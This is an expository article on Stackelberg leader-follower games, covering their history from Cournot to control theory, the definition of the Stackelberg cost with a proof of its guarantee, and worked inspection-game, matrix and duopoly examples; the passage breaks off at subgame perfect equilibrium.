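# Stackelberg equilibrium for a leader facing a rational follower: definition, Stackelberg cost and guarantee

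## Leaders, followers and the order of moves

A Stackelberg game is a mathematical model of two decision-makers who choose one after the other. The leader moves first and cannot take its choice back. The follower sees that choice and then picks whatever is best for itself. The leader can predict this reaction and take it into account when choosing. Examples of leaders are a government that sets a policy before private firms respond and a company that builds a large factory before a rival enters its market.

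The Stackelberg model belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Many of the best-known games are simultaneous, meaning each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the order of moves matters, and so does what the second player knows when it moves. The main quantity of interest is the Stackelberg cost, the lowest worst-case cost the leader can secure by moving first against a follower that acts in its own interest.

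### From Cournot's springs to control theory

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which each seller owns a mineral spring and both sell identical water. The price depends on the total amount they sell, so each owner's profit depends on the other's output. Cournot supposed that each owner takes the other's output as given, because he "can have no direct influence" over it, and picks the output that is most profitable for himself. If the owners keep adjusting in this way, they end at a pair of outputs where each is the best response to the other.

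The weak point is the belief each owner holds on the way there. He expects the rival's output to stay put, and it does not. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*, argues that Cournot knew perfectly well that he was giving his proprietors incorrect beliefs. (He also argues that textbooks misread Cournot on another point: the owners in the 1838 book control their sales by adjusting the price, and only their beliefs concern quantities.)

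An owner who noticed that the rival reacts could exploit that reaction. Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, built this into the duopoly in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). He opens the book by explaining that economists had a settled account of monopoly and of markets with many competitors, but still disagreed about the cases in between. In his version of the duopoly, one firm, the leader, works out what the rival would produce in response to each output the leader might choose, then chooses the output that leaves it best off once the rival has responded. The rival still behaves as Cournot described, taking the other firm's output as given. That assumption is now correct, because the leader's output does not change.

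Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* works through a case with two retailers and linear demand, in which the leader earns twice the follower's profit. Because leading is more profitable, von Stackelberg doubted that the arrangement could last. He expected the follower to try again for dominance until both firms were trying to lead at once, a situation he named the Bowley duopoly. Each firm then produces a leader's output in the false belief that the other will follow. In Wako and Ohta's case, the retail price falls to the wholesale price, and neither retailer earns anything without outside compensation. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, also doubts that leadership lasts, and concludes that firms playing a dynamic game return to Cournot's equilibrium.

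Von Stackelberg did not assume, as later users of his model do, that something outside the game determines who leads. Wako and Ohta point to the usual economic explanation of how a player becomes the leader, which is that it must make a large investment it cannot undo, such as a stockpile or a new plant.

Eric Maskin, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2007, wrote in praise of the English edition of von Stackelberg's book that it anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. This is a set of plans that remain optimal for every player at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The standard way to find such plans is backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define as finding the best last moves for whoever makes them, then working back in time with those moves taken as given. In a Stackelberg game, this means solving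 the follower's problem before the leader's, the reverse of the order in which they act.

The idea entered control theory, the engineering of steering systems that change over time, in the early 1970s. Chen and Cruz (1972), in *Stackelburg solution for two-person games with biased information patterns*, extended it from a single exchange of moves to games that unfold over time. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, dealt with a difficulty that does not arise in a one-shot duopoly. The leader's best plan at the start may stop being best partway through, and a leader free to revise it would then do so. The vocabulary had settled by 1980, when Basar and Olsder, in *Team-Optimal Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategies in Hierarchical Control Problems*, described the leader as the player with the ability or power to enforce its strategy on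 the other. They also mentioned extensions to several followers and several leaders.

### Costs, commitment and observation

The leader chooses an action x, and the follower chooses an action y. The leader's cost is L(x, y) and the follower's is F(x, y), and each player wants its own cost to be low. Economists more often use payoffs, where higher is better, but changing the sign converts one to the other, so a profit of 5 is a cost of −5. Because L and F need not be opposites, some outcomes can be bad for both players and others good for both, so the leader can gain by steering the follower as well as by defending against it.

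Each player cares only about its own function, so the follower ignores L and the leader uses F only to predict what the follower will do.

A commitment is a choice that the leader announces and cannot change after the follower has responded. The game in Shah's university course slides, *CSC304 Lecture 7*, explicitly begins with such a commitment. If the leader could announce one choice and switch after seeing the follower's response y, the follower would have to guess at the switch, and the game would be close to a simultaneous one.

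The leader can commit to a strategy rather than a single action. In Basar and Olsder's control problems, the leader announces a rule for acting as the system evolves, and the follower knows the rule but not the particular value the leader will end up applying. Similarly, a tax office might publish the share of returns it will audit without saying whose.

The follower must also learn x before it chooses y, and the leader must know that the follower will learn it.

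In the simplest textbook version, both players know both cost functions, but the game does not require this. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, states that the leader knows the follower's cost function, but the follower may not know the leader's. The follower doesn't have to predict anything, because it sees x and then minimises its own cost over y. The leader must predict the follower's choice, and needs to know F to do so. Chen and Cruz recommended the approach for the case where one player knows both functions and the other knows only its own.

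Cruz adds that a player who could lead may sometimes do better by following. That player would then have a reason to reveal its costs, so that the other player had enough information to lead.

### An inspection game

Inspection games model situations in which one party checks whether another is keeping to the rules. According to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, in *Inspection games*, they grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and now also cover auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In a small example, the leader is an inspector who either inspects or does not, and the follower is an inspected party who either complies or cheats. Each cell gives the leader's cost and then the follower's.

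| | Follower complies | Follower cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader does not inspect** | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |
| **Leader inspects** | 1, 0 | 6, 9 |

Inspecting a follower who complies costs the leader 1. Cheating costs the leader 10 if it goes undetected and 6 if it is caught, including the cost of the inspection. The follower's cost is 0 if it complies, whether or not the leader inspects. If it cheats, it gains 1 without an inspection and loses 9 with one. The leader is far worse off catching a cheating follower than facing a compliant one, so it would rather deter cheating than catch it.

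Suppose first that the two players choose simultaneously, so neither leads. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In terms of costs, (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if L(x\*, y\*) ≤ L(x, y\*) for every x and F(x\*, y\*) ≤ F(x\*, y) for every y. Cournot's pair of outputs is a Nash equilibrium, and *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (2025) notes that Cournot had the idea over a century before John Nash generalized it.

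No cell of the table is a pure Nash equilibrium. If the leader does not inspect, the follower prefers to cheat, and if the follower cheats, the leader prefers to inspect. If the leader inspects, the follower prefers to comply, and if the follower complies, the leader prefers not to inspect.

In equilibrium, both players therefore randomize, and each judges an option by its average cost. Let the leader inspect with probability p. The follower's cost is 0 if it complies. If it cheats, its cost is −1 with probability 1 − p and 9 with probability p, which averages to 10p − 1. The follower randomizes only if these average costs are equal, so 10p − 1 = 0 and p = 1/10.

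When the follower cheats with probability q, the leader's expected cost is 10q without inspecting and (1 − q) + 6q = 1 + 5q with inspecting. These are equal when q = 1/5, which gives the leader a Nash cost of 2. The follower's cost at the same equilibrium is 0.

The inspection rate of 1/10 follows from the follower's costs, and the cheating rate of 1/5 from the leader's. If a new law raised the cost of being caught from 9 to 19, the inspection rate would fall to 1/20 and the follower would cheat as often as before. Each player in a simultaneous game thus has to know the other's cost function to work out its own part of the equilibrium. A follower who can see the leader's commitment does not need to know the leader's cost function.

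The leader also cannot count on its Nash cost of 2. If it inspects one time in ten, its average cost is 0.1 when the follower complies and 9.6 when the follower cheats. These average to 2 only if the follower complies 4/5 of the time and cheats 1/5 of the time. But at that inspection rate the follower is indifferent between complying and cheating, so it can cheat more often without raising its own cost.

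The security level is the lowest cost that the leader can be sure not to exceed, whatever the follower does. It is the smallest of the worst-case costs of the leader's choices. The worst-case cost is 10 if the leader does not inspect and 6 if it does. Acting at random does not help here. If the leader inspects with probability p, the worst case is always a follower who cheats, which gives an average cost of 10(1 − p) + 6p = 10 − 4p. This is smallest when p = 1, so the security level is 6, and the leader secures it by always inspecting.

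The leader can compute the security level without knowing F, which is useful, but the security level therefore ignores the follower's incentives. The 6 arises only if the follower cheats when inspection is certain, at a cost to itself of 9 instead of 0. A hostile or careless follower might do that, but one that minimises its own cost would not. A leader that prepares for that response accepts a higher cost to guard against an opponent it may not face.

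### What a rational follower does

In this setting, calling the follower "rational" means making five assumptions, some much easier to satisfy than others. It does not imply that the follower is clever, well disposed or hostile.

1. The follower sees the commitment before it chooses. If the leader has committed to probabilities, the follower knows the probabilities but not how the draw will come out. The book chapter *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* makes the same assumption about an attacker, who observes the defender's strategy and then optimises its own payoff.

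2. It believes the commitment. Shah lists this separately from observation, with good reason. An inspector who has promised to inspect every time, and whose follower then complies, would save 1 by staying at home. A follower who suspects as much has seen the announcement perfectly well and still does not act on it.

3. It knows its own costs. The inspected party has to know that being caught costs it 9, and that cheating unseen gains it only 1. It can be wholly ignorant of the leader's 10 and 6.

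4. It minimises those costs exactly. If cheating costs the follower a hundredth more than complying, it complies, just as surely as if the difference were 9. Small differences count in full, and habit, haste and rounding play no part. When two actions cost it exactly the same, this assumption does not settle which one it takes.

5. It looks no further than this one game. The follower does not accept a loss today in order to teach the leader a lesson for tomorrow, and it does not weigh its reputation or try to change places with the leader. Von Stackelberg's own duopolist, who gives in for a while and then fights to regain the market, breaks this assumption.

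## The follower's best responses and the Stackelberg cost

A follower that meets these five assumptions may still have several equally good actions to choose from. For each possible commitment, the leader can list these best responses and find the highest cost it could incur from any of them. It then picks the commitment for which this highest cost is lowest, and that lowest value is the Stackelberg cost.

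### The best-response set

Let X be the set of actions open to the leader and Y the set open to the follower. For each x in X, the best-response set M(x) contains every action that minimises the follower's cost once the leader has chosen x:

M(x) = {y in Y : F(x, y) ≤ F(x, z) for every z in Y}

Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019) use this notation in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*. Control theorists call the same set the rational reaction set (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981, *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*) or the rational response set (Basar and Cruz, 1981, *Concepts and Methods in Multi-Person Coordination and Control*).

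In the inspection game, the set has one member for each of the leader's actions: M(do not inspect) = {cheat} and M(inspect) = {comply}.

In a larger example, each player has three actions. The leader chooses a row, the follower sees it and chooses a column, and each cell again lists the leader's cost and then the follower's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
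| **Row 2** | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 9, 5 |
| **Row 3** | 5, 1 | 6, 4 | 1, 2 |

M(x) contains the columns where the second number in row x, the follower's cost, is smallest. In row 1 the follower's costs are 2, 1 and 3, so it chooses column 2. In row 2 they are 0, 0 and 5, so columns 1 and 2 tie and M(row 2) contains both. In row 3 they are 1, 4 and 2, so it chooses column 1.

The follower would like the leader to choose row 2, where the follower can have a cost of 0, but the row is already fixed when the follower moves, so it compares costs only within that row. Adding 100 to all three of its costs in row 1, or doubling them, would not change its response there. As long as the follower really does minimise its cost, all the leader needs to know about F is which columns have the lowest value in each row.

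The table has nine cells, but only four can occur if the follower is rational: row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1 or column 2, and row 3 with column 1. The leader has to choose well among these four.

### The Stackelberg cost

Row 2 could cost the leader 2 or 3, depending on which of its two best responses the follower happens to take. To compare row 2 with the others, the leader needs a single figure for it, and the definition uses the higher one. For any action x, let W(x) be the leader's worst cost over M(x):

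W(x) = the maximum of L(x, y) over all y in M(x)

The Stackelberg cost J\* is the smallest of these worst costs:

J\* = the minimum of W(x) over all x in X

A Stackelberg strategy is an action whose worst cost equals J\*. A Stackelberg strategy and any one of the follower's best responses to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

| Leader's action | Follower's best responses | Leader's cost at each | Worst cost W(x) |
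|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Column 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Row 2 | Columns 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Row 3 | Column 1 | 5 | 5 |

The smallest entry in the last column is 3, so J\* = 3 and the leader chooses row 2. The game has two Stackelberg equilibria, row 2 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2.

W(x) takes a maximum because the leader does not know how the follower will break ties among its best responses and prepares for the worst case. The follower ignores L, so it is not trying to hurt the leader. When the follower has only one best response, the maximum has no effect.

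The order of the steps also matters. The leader's lowest cost in the table is the 0 in row 1, column 1, but a leader that chose row 1 would have a cost of 4, because the follower lowers its own cost by 1 by moving to column 2. Row 3 contains a cost of 1 for the leader, but the follower prefers column 1, where the leader's cost is 5. Even if the leader's cost in row 1, column 1 were −1000, J\* would still be 3.

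In the inspection game without randomising, the leader's worst cost is 10 if it does not inspect, since the follower then cheats. If the leader inspects, the follower complies, and the leader's worst cost is 1, the cost of the inspection. So J\* = 1, and the Stackelberg equilibrium is for the leader to inspect and the follower to comply.

### From one best response to several

Early work on Stackelberg games dealt with followers that had exactly one best response to each of the leader's choices, as von Stackelberg's duopolist did. Simaan and Cruz took the same approach in their 1973 work on control problems. When the follower has a single best response m(x) to every x, the leader doesn't need to consider a worst case and minimises its own cost L(x, m(x)). Caruso and colleagues call this the classical Stackelberg game and distinguish it from versions in which the follower can have several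 best responses.

It is reasonable to assume a single best response in some models. If the follower's cost curves strictly upwards in its own action, like a bowl, it cannot have two lowest points. *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games* (Staňková and De Schutter, 2011) uses the equivalent condition for profits, strict concavity, to ensure that the follower's response is unique. But in a game with few actions, ties like the one in row 2 come up easily, and the function m(x) then does not exist.

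*On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (Leitmann, 1978) extended the definition to a follower with more than one rational response. The leader compares its actions x by their worst cost over M(x), the set of rational responses to x. The resulting strategy, in Leitmann's words, "guarantees him a cost value that cannot be exceeded", whichever rational response the follower makes. If every M(x) has one member, this definition gives the same answer as the older one.

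*Nonclassical Control Problems and Stackelberg Games* (Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, 1978), published the same year as Leitmann's extension, also lets the response be a set. Its leader minimises over the follower's best responses as well as over its own actions, which amounts to assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The paper also covers a case that the definition above omits. With infinitely many actions, the follower may have no best response, because for every action there is another that costs it slightly less. The paper assigns the leader an infinite cost for any choice that puts the follower in this position, so the leader avoids such choices if it can.

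In 1981, Basar and Cruz defined a reaction function for the case where the follower's best response is unique, and had the leader minimise its cost along it. When the response is not unique, they write that there is no unique way of defining the solution, and offer the worst-case rule as one possibility, by which the leader can "secure his losses". They are right to call it one possibility, because the follower's rationality determines M(x) but not how the leader should treat several members of M(x). The advantage of the worst-case rule is that it needs no further assumption about the follower.

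The term "Stackelberg cost" appears in Basar and Olsder's textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, first published in 1982. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014) uses the same term for the leader's cost in multi-period games, in the simpler case where each follower has a unique response.

Caruso and colleagues call J\* the pessimistic value or the security value. The second name is easy to confuse with the security level, which holds against any behaviour by the follower, whereas J\* holds only against rational responses. In the inspection game without randomising, the security level is 6 and J\* is 1.

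Some definitions use payoffs instead of costs. The follower then maximises its payoff, and the leader takes the action that maximises its own lowest payoff over the follower's best-response set. Ho and colleagues use this form, as do Staňková and De Schutter. The leader chooses the same action either way.

The worst-case rule extends to several followers. Basar and Cruz give the example of a town that wants the chemical plants along a river to treat their waste, and that can offer subsidies or impose penalties. Each plant responds both to the town's policy and to what the other plants do. If the plants do not cooperate, the natural replacement for a best response is a Nash equilibrium among them, given the town's policy, and M(x) becomes the set of all such equilibria. Leitmann applied the generalised strategy to many followers in the 1978 paper, and the approach is still in use. *Stackelberg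 Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies a leader that does not know which equilibrium its followers will settle on, and so judges each choice by the worst equilibrium that could result.

### The guarantee and its proof

The value of J\* lies in what it allows the leader to be sure of. Suppose that X and Y are finite and that x\* is a Stackelberg strategy. Then two things hold:

1. If the follower responds to x\* with any action in M(x\*), the leader's cost is at most J\*.
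2. For every commitment x the leader could make, M(x) contains at least one action that costs the leader J\* or more. So no commitment secures a cost below J\*.

The first part follows from the definition of the worst cost. W(x\*) is the leader's largest cost over M(x\*), so L(x\*, y) ≤ W(x\*) for every y in M(x\*). Because x\* is a Stackelberg strategy, W(x\*) = J\*, and therefore L(x\*, y) ≤ J\*.

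For the second part, take any commitment x. Since M(x) is finite, it contains a response y′ that costs the leader exactly W(x). J\* is the smallest of all the worst costs, so L(x, y′) = W(x) ≥ J\*. Because y′ is a best response, a leader that knows only that the follower is rational cannot rule it out.

The proof's only assumption about the follower is that its response belongs to M(x). The result holds whether the follower is friendly or hostile, whether or not it knows L, and however it breaks ties, including at random.

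If M(x) is infinite, there may be no response that costs the leader exactly W(x), but there are responses whose cost to the leader is as close to W(x) as one likes. The second part then becomes that the leader cannot guarantee any cost below J\*, which is just as useful in practice.

Together, the two parts show that J\* is the lowest worst-case cost that the leader can secure. The leader's actual cost can be lower. In the three-by-three game, the follower may respond to row 2 with column 1, and the leader's cost is then 2 rather than 3. The second part also does not rule out that the leader could do better than 3 with some other commitment if it is lucky, but the leader cannot count on this.

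Staňková and De Schutter describe the profit version of the Stackelberg cost as the leader's profit when it plays its Stackelberg strategy. That is right if the follower has a unique best response. If it has several, the number is the least the leader will earn, and the actual profit may be higher. Under their definition, any best response to the Stackelberg strategy forms an equilibrium with it, so a game can have several equilibrium outcomes for the leader but only one Stackelberg value.

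The guarantee also covers only responses in M(x). If the leader commits to row 2 and the follower responds with column 3, the leader's cost is 9, three times J\*. A rational follower would never choose column 3 there, because its own cost would be 5 instead of 0, so the 9 does not enter the calculation. Responses outside M(x) are not always worse for the leader. In row 1 the follower's best response costs the leader 4, while the two inferior ones cost it 0 and 3. In row 3 the two inferior responses cost it 6 and 1.

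A leader that is unsure whether its follower is rational must choose between the two rows. Row 1 never costs more than 4, whatever the follower does. Row 2 never costs more than 3 if the follower is rational, but may cost 9 if it is not. J\* does not account for how likely the follower is to be irrational.

### Existence and uniqueness in finite games

If both players have finitely many actions and the leader does not randomise, there is always a Stackelberg strategy. For any leader action x, the follower has finitely many costs to compare, so at least one action gives the smallest cost and belongs to M(x). The leader also has finitely many costs over M(x), and W(x) is the largest of them. Since the leader has finitely many actions, one of the values W(x) is the smallest. That value is J\*, and any action that gives it is a Stackelberg strategy.

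The argument is also a method of calculation. For each row, the leader finds the cells where the follower's cost is lowest and records its own highest cost among those cells. A computer can solve a game with a thousand actions on each side, which has a million cells, almost instantly.

Pure Nash equilibria don't come with this assurance. The inspection game has none, but it does have a Stackelberg strategy without any randomising.

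The argument requires the lists to be finite. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) notes that the worst-case problem may have no solution when the players choose from a continuous range, even if their cost functions are continuous. A solution may also fail to exist when the leader can commit to probabilities, as *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) shows with an example that has only two actions per player.

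A Stackelberg strategy may not be unique. If the leader's cost in row 2, column 2 were 4 instead of 3, rows 1 and 2 would both have a worst cost of 4, and both would be Stackelberg strategies. The Stackelberg cost J\* is unique, because a list of numbers has only one smallest value, and here it would be 4. A leader who wants only the best guarantee could pick either row.

The leader might still have a reason to prefer row 2. In the altered game, row 1 costs it exactly 4 against a rational follower, while row 2 costs it either 4 or 2. The definition of J\* treats the rows as equal because it compares only their worst costs. The follower also prefers row 2, where its cost is 0 instead of 1.

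Having several Nash equilibria causes more trouble than having several Stackelberg strategies. The leader's cost can differ between Nash equilibria, in which case the game has no single value for the leader, and the players may aim for different equilibria. With several Stackelberg strategies, the players don't need to coordinate, because the leader picks one and the follower sees it. The leader's worst cost is J\* whichever one it picks.

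### How J\* changes when the players have more options

Giving the leader an extra action can lower J\* but never raise it. J\* is the minimum of a list with one number for each of the leader's actions, and adding a number to a list cannot increase its minimum.

Giving the follower an extra action can raise or lower J\*, because the follower acts only in its own interest and the new action can change M(x) in every row at once. Suppose the follower in the three-by-three game had only column 2. The leader's costs would be 4, 3 and 6, and J\* would be 3. Now add column 3. The follower still prefers column 2 in rows 1 and 2, but in row 3 it moves to column 3, where the leader's cost is 1. J\* falls to 1, and the leader switches to row 3. Adding column 1 then restores the full game. In row 3 the follower now prefers column 1, where the leader's cost is 5, and J\* rises back to 3.

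The leader's action can be a single move or a rule, depending on the game. Ho and colleagues stress that the leader is the player who announces its strategy first, who need not act first. They study games in which the leader announces a rule, the follower acts, and the leader then does what the rule prescribes for that action. The definitions of M(x) and J\* stay the same if x stands for the whole rule.

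In the inspection game, an inspector who saw the follower's action before deciding whether to inspect would have four rules to choose from.

| Leader's rule | Follower's cost if it complies | Follower's cost if it cheats | Best response | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 0 | −1 | Cheat | 10 |
| Always inspect | 0 | 9 | Comply | 1 |
| Inspect only if the follower cheats | 0 | 9 | Comply | 0 |
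| Inspect only if the follower complies | 0 | −1 | Cheat | 10 |

The two unconditional rules are the old actions, with the same worst costs as before. The third rule lowers J\* from 1 to 0, the leader's lowest cost in the game. The follower complies to avoid an inspection, which therefore never takes place. Few inspectors could use this rule, since they usually inspect to find out whether anyone has cheated.

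Ho and colleagues show that in many problems of this kind the leader can do as well as if the follower shared its goal, because the rule gives the follower a reason to choose the action that suits the leader best. They also point out that a follower may not believe a threat of a penalty so severe that carrying it out would damage the leader too. The inspector's rule doesn't have this problem, because the leader's cost is 6 if it inspects a cheat and 10 if it leaves the cheat alone.

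### The duopoly

Von Stackelberg's own example has a continuous range of actions, so the argument for finite games does not apply and the leader has to find its minimum directly. Two firms sell the same product. The leader produces x units and the follower produces y. The price margin, meaning the price less the cost of producing a unit, is 24 − x − y. The more the firms produce between them, the less they earn on each unit. Each firm's profit is its output times the margin, and its cost, in the sense used here, is minus its profit:

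L(x, y) = −x(24 − x − y)

F(x, y) = −y(24 − x − y)

The follower sees x and chooses y. Completing the square in its cost function gives

F(x, y) = (y − (24 − x)/2)² − ((24 − x)/2)²

The second term does not depend on y, so the follower can only affect the first. The first term is a square, so it is smallest when it is zero, which happens only at y = (24 − x)/2. So when x is at most 24, M(x) has a single member, m(x) = (24 − x)/2. If the leader produced more than 24, the margin would be negative whatever the follower did, so the follower would produce nothing.

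With only one best response for each x, the leader's worst cost is its cost at that response. If the follower produces (24 − x)/2, the margin is also (24 − x)/2, and so

L(x, m(x)) = −x(24 − x)/2 = (x − 12)²/2 − 72

This is smallest at x = 12, where it equals −72, so the Stackelberg cost is −72, a profit of 72 for the leader. The follower responds with m(12) = 6, so the margin is 24 − 18 = 6 and the follower's profit is 36.

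If the firms chose their outputs simultaneously, they would produce the Cournot outputs, where each is the best response to the other. The conditions x = (24 − y)/2 and y = (24 − x)/2 both hold only when each firm produces 8. The margin is then 8 and each firm earns 64. The table compares several outputs the leader might commit to, including these two.

| Leader's output x | Follower's response m(x) | Margin | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
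|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 54 | 81 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 54 | 9 |

The leader earns more because the follower cuts its output in response. If both start at 8 units and the leader produces one more while the follower does not react, the margin falls from 8 to 7 and the leader earns 9 × 7 = 63, slightly less than the 64 it earned before. But a follower that sees the leader produce 9 cuts its own output to 7.5, so the margin falls only to 7.5 and the leader earns 67.5. The follower cuts half a unit for every unit the leader adds, so the margin falls half as fast as it would if the follower's output stayed fixed. The leader's profit peaks at 12 units. Beyond that, the loss from a lower margin on the units it already sells exceeds the profit on the additional units.

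When one firm leads instead of both moving simultaneously, the leader's profit rises by 8 and the follower's falls by 28, so their combined profit falls from 128 to 108. Buyers are better off, since they get 18 units instead of 16 at a price that is 2 lower.

These proportions do not depend on the number 24. Caruso and colleagues solve the case in which the price is a − b(x + y) and each unit costs c to produce. The leader's output is (a − c)/(2b) and the follower's is (a − c)/(4b). Setting a − c = 24 and b = 1 gives the 12 and 6 above. The lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2025), from the University of Pisa, give the same result with b = 1. So with linear demand and equal unit costs, the leader always produces twice as much as the follower and, since both earn the same margin per unit, makes twice the profit. The leader also produces as much as a monopolist would, though in the example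 above a monopolist would earn a margin of 12 per unit instead of 6.

The pair (12, 6) gives the two firms' outputs, but the leader's choice of 12 also depends on how the follower would respond to other outputs. The leader expects the follower to produce 9 units in response to 6, 8 in response to 8, 4 in response to 16, and so on. Caruso and colleagues therefore distinguish the Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a pair of actions, from the subgame perfect equilibrium, which pairs the leader's action with the follower's whole response function. In the duopoly, the subgame perfect equilibrium is 12 together with m(x) = (24 − x)/2 for every leader output x up to 24, and zero beyond. When the follower always has a single best response, the two concepts give the same actions, and either equilibrium can be derived from the other.

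The leader's best response to the follower's 6 units is 9 units, not the 12 it produces. If it could cut its output to 9 after the follower had settled on 6, the margin would rise to 9 and its profit would rise from 72 to 81. But a follower that expected the cut would produce more than 6, so the leader earns 72 only because it cannot make this change.

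## When the follower has several best responses

In the duopoly, the follower has one best output for each output of the leader, so the leader can predict the response exactly. When M(x) has several members, the follower's costs don't determine which one it will choose. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, calls the leader's problem ill-posed in this case, because a single choice of x can lead to different costs for the leader. The leader needs a further assumption about how the follower breaks ties.

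J\* rests on the assumption that ties go against the leader, which gives the pessimistic version of the Stackelberg problem. The optimistic version assumes that ties go in the leader's favour. Its value is

the minimum of L(x, y) over all pairs with x in X and y in M(x)

In effect, the optimistic leader chooses both x and y, provided y is a best response to x. The optimistic value never exceeds J\*, and the two are equal when the follower always has a single best response. In the three-by-three game, the optimistic value is 2 and J\* is 3, but the leader chooses row 2 either way.

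### Pessimistic and optimistic leaders

The two assumptions can also lead to different choices. In a game that Caruso and colleagues use, the leader chooses T or B and the follower then chooses Q or R. The follower's cost is 0 in every cell, so it is always indifferent between Q and R.

| | Follower plays Q | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays T** | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |

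Q and R are both best responses to either action. The leader's worst cost is 3 if it plays T and 4 if it plays B, so a pessimistic leader plays T and guarantees itself a cost of at most 3. An optimistic leader compares the lowest costs, which are 2 for T and 1 for B, and plays B. If the follower then plays R, the leader's cost is 4. This is more than J\*, even though the follower has responded rationally, because the guarantee covers only a leader that plays its Stackelberg strategy.

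The two versions also have different equilibrium pairs. In the pessimistic version, T forms an equilibrium with either response, since the leader has allowed for both. In the optimistic version, B forms an equilibrium only with Q, the response the leader was counting on.

Many authors call the pessimistic version weak and the optimistic version strong. Caruso and colleagues trace these names to *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (Breton, Alj and Haurie, 1988). The names are easy to misread, because only the weak version gives the leader a guarantee.

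The same conflict arises in the inspection game if cheating without an inspection gains the follower nothing, so that its cost there is 0 instead of −1. The follower is then indifferent between complying and cheating when the leader does not inspect. The pessimistic leader still inspects, at a cost of 1. The optimistic leader does not inspect and expects a cost of 0, assuming that the follower will comply when cheating gains it nothing, but incurs a cost of 10 if the follower cheats.

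A follower that doesn't care about L has no more reason to help the leader than to harm it. To help, it would also have to know the leader's costs, and the model doesn't assume that it does. The usual defence of optimism is that an indifferent follower loses nothing by helping the leader, which *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* accepts as reasonable when there is only one follower.

A better defence is that the leader can sometimes remove the tie. If it could promise the follower 0.01 for playing Q after B, Q would be the only best response to B, and the leader's cost would be 1.01. A leader that can commit to probabilities can often remove the tie by adjusting them slightly. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, note that the two values then coincide in almost all finite games, although a leader that plays the optimistic commitment itself may still face a tie.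 The game with T and B is an exception because no mixture of the two gives the follower a preference.

Bulinski and colleagues report that most research on computing Stackelberg strategies uses the optimistic version, partly because it is easier to compute in important classes of games.

### Probabilities on ties

A leader may have some idea of how the follower breaks ties without being certain. The intermediate version, which Mallozzi and Morgan introduced in the 1990s, lets the leader attach a probability to each member of M(x) and minimise its average cost. If M(x) consists of y₁, …, yₖ and the leader gives them probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, its cost at x is

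p₁L(x, y₁) + … + pₖL(x, yₖ)

Suppose the leader expects the indifferent follower to play Q with probability α, whichever action the leader takes. The leader's average cost is 2α + 3(1 − α) = 3 − α if it plays T and α + 4(1 − α) = 4 − 3α if it plays B. These are equal at α = 1/2, so the leader should play B if it thinks Q is more likely than R, and T if it thinks R is more likely. In the altered inspection game, an inspector who thinks an uninspected follower cheats with probability q has an average cost of 10q if it stays at home, so it should inspect only if q is above 1/10.

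The intermediate value always lies between the optimistic value and J\*. For each x, the average cost over M(x) lies between the lowest and highest costs over M(x), and taking the minimum over x preserves this order.

The leader's best commitment in the intermediate case can differ from the best commitment in either extreme case. Caruso and colleagues give an example in which both players choose from the interval [−1, 1], with L(x, y) = x + y and F(x, y) = |y² − x⁴|. The follower's best responses to x are x² and −x², and the leader prefers −x². The table gives the leader's cost at two commitments.

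| Leader's commitment | If the follower plays −x² | If the follower plays x² |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 (optimistic) | −2 | 0 |
| x = −1/2 (pessimistic) | −3/4 | −1/4 |

Let α now be the probability of the unfavourable response x². The average cost is x + (2α − 1)x², and the best commitment is x = −1 for every α up to 3/4. Above 3/4 it moves gradually towards −1/2, which it reaches only when the leader is certain of the unfavourable response. At α = 0.9, the best commitment is x = −0.625. So a leader can be fairly sceptical about the follower's goodwill and still do best with the optimistic choice x = −1. Compared with that choice, the pessimistic choice x = −1/2 raises the cost by 5/4 if the response is favourable and lowers it by only 1/4 if it is unfavourable.

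The leader has to estimate these probabilities from past behaviour or guess them, because the follower's costs are equal for all members of M(x) and so don't determine them. One simplification puts all the probability on the members of M(x) that are best and worst for the leader, which leaves a single number to estimate for each x. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) treats the optimistic and pessimistic versions as extremes and describes the formulations in between as more realistic. They may well be, but they guarantee only the leader's average cost, and only if its probabilities are right.

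### Subgame perfect equilibrium

Most economists would analyse a Stackelberg game through subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. An action x̄ for the leader and a response rule φ for the follower form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

1. φ(x) belongs to M(x) for every x in X.
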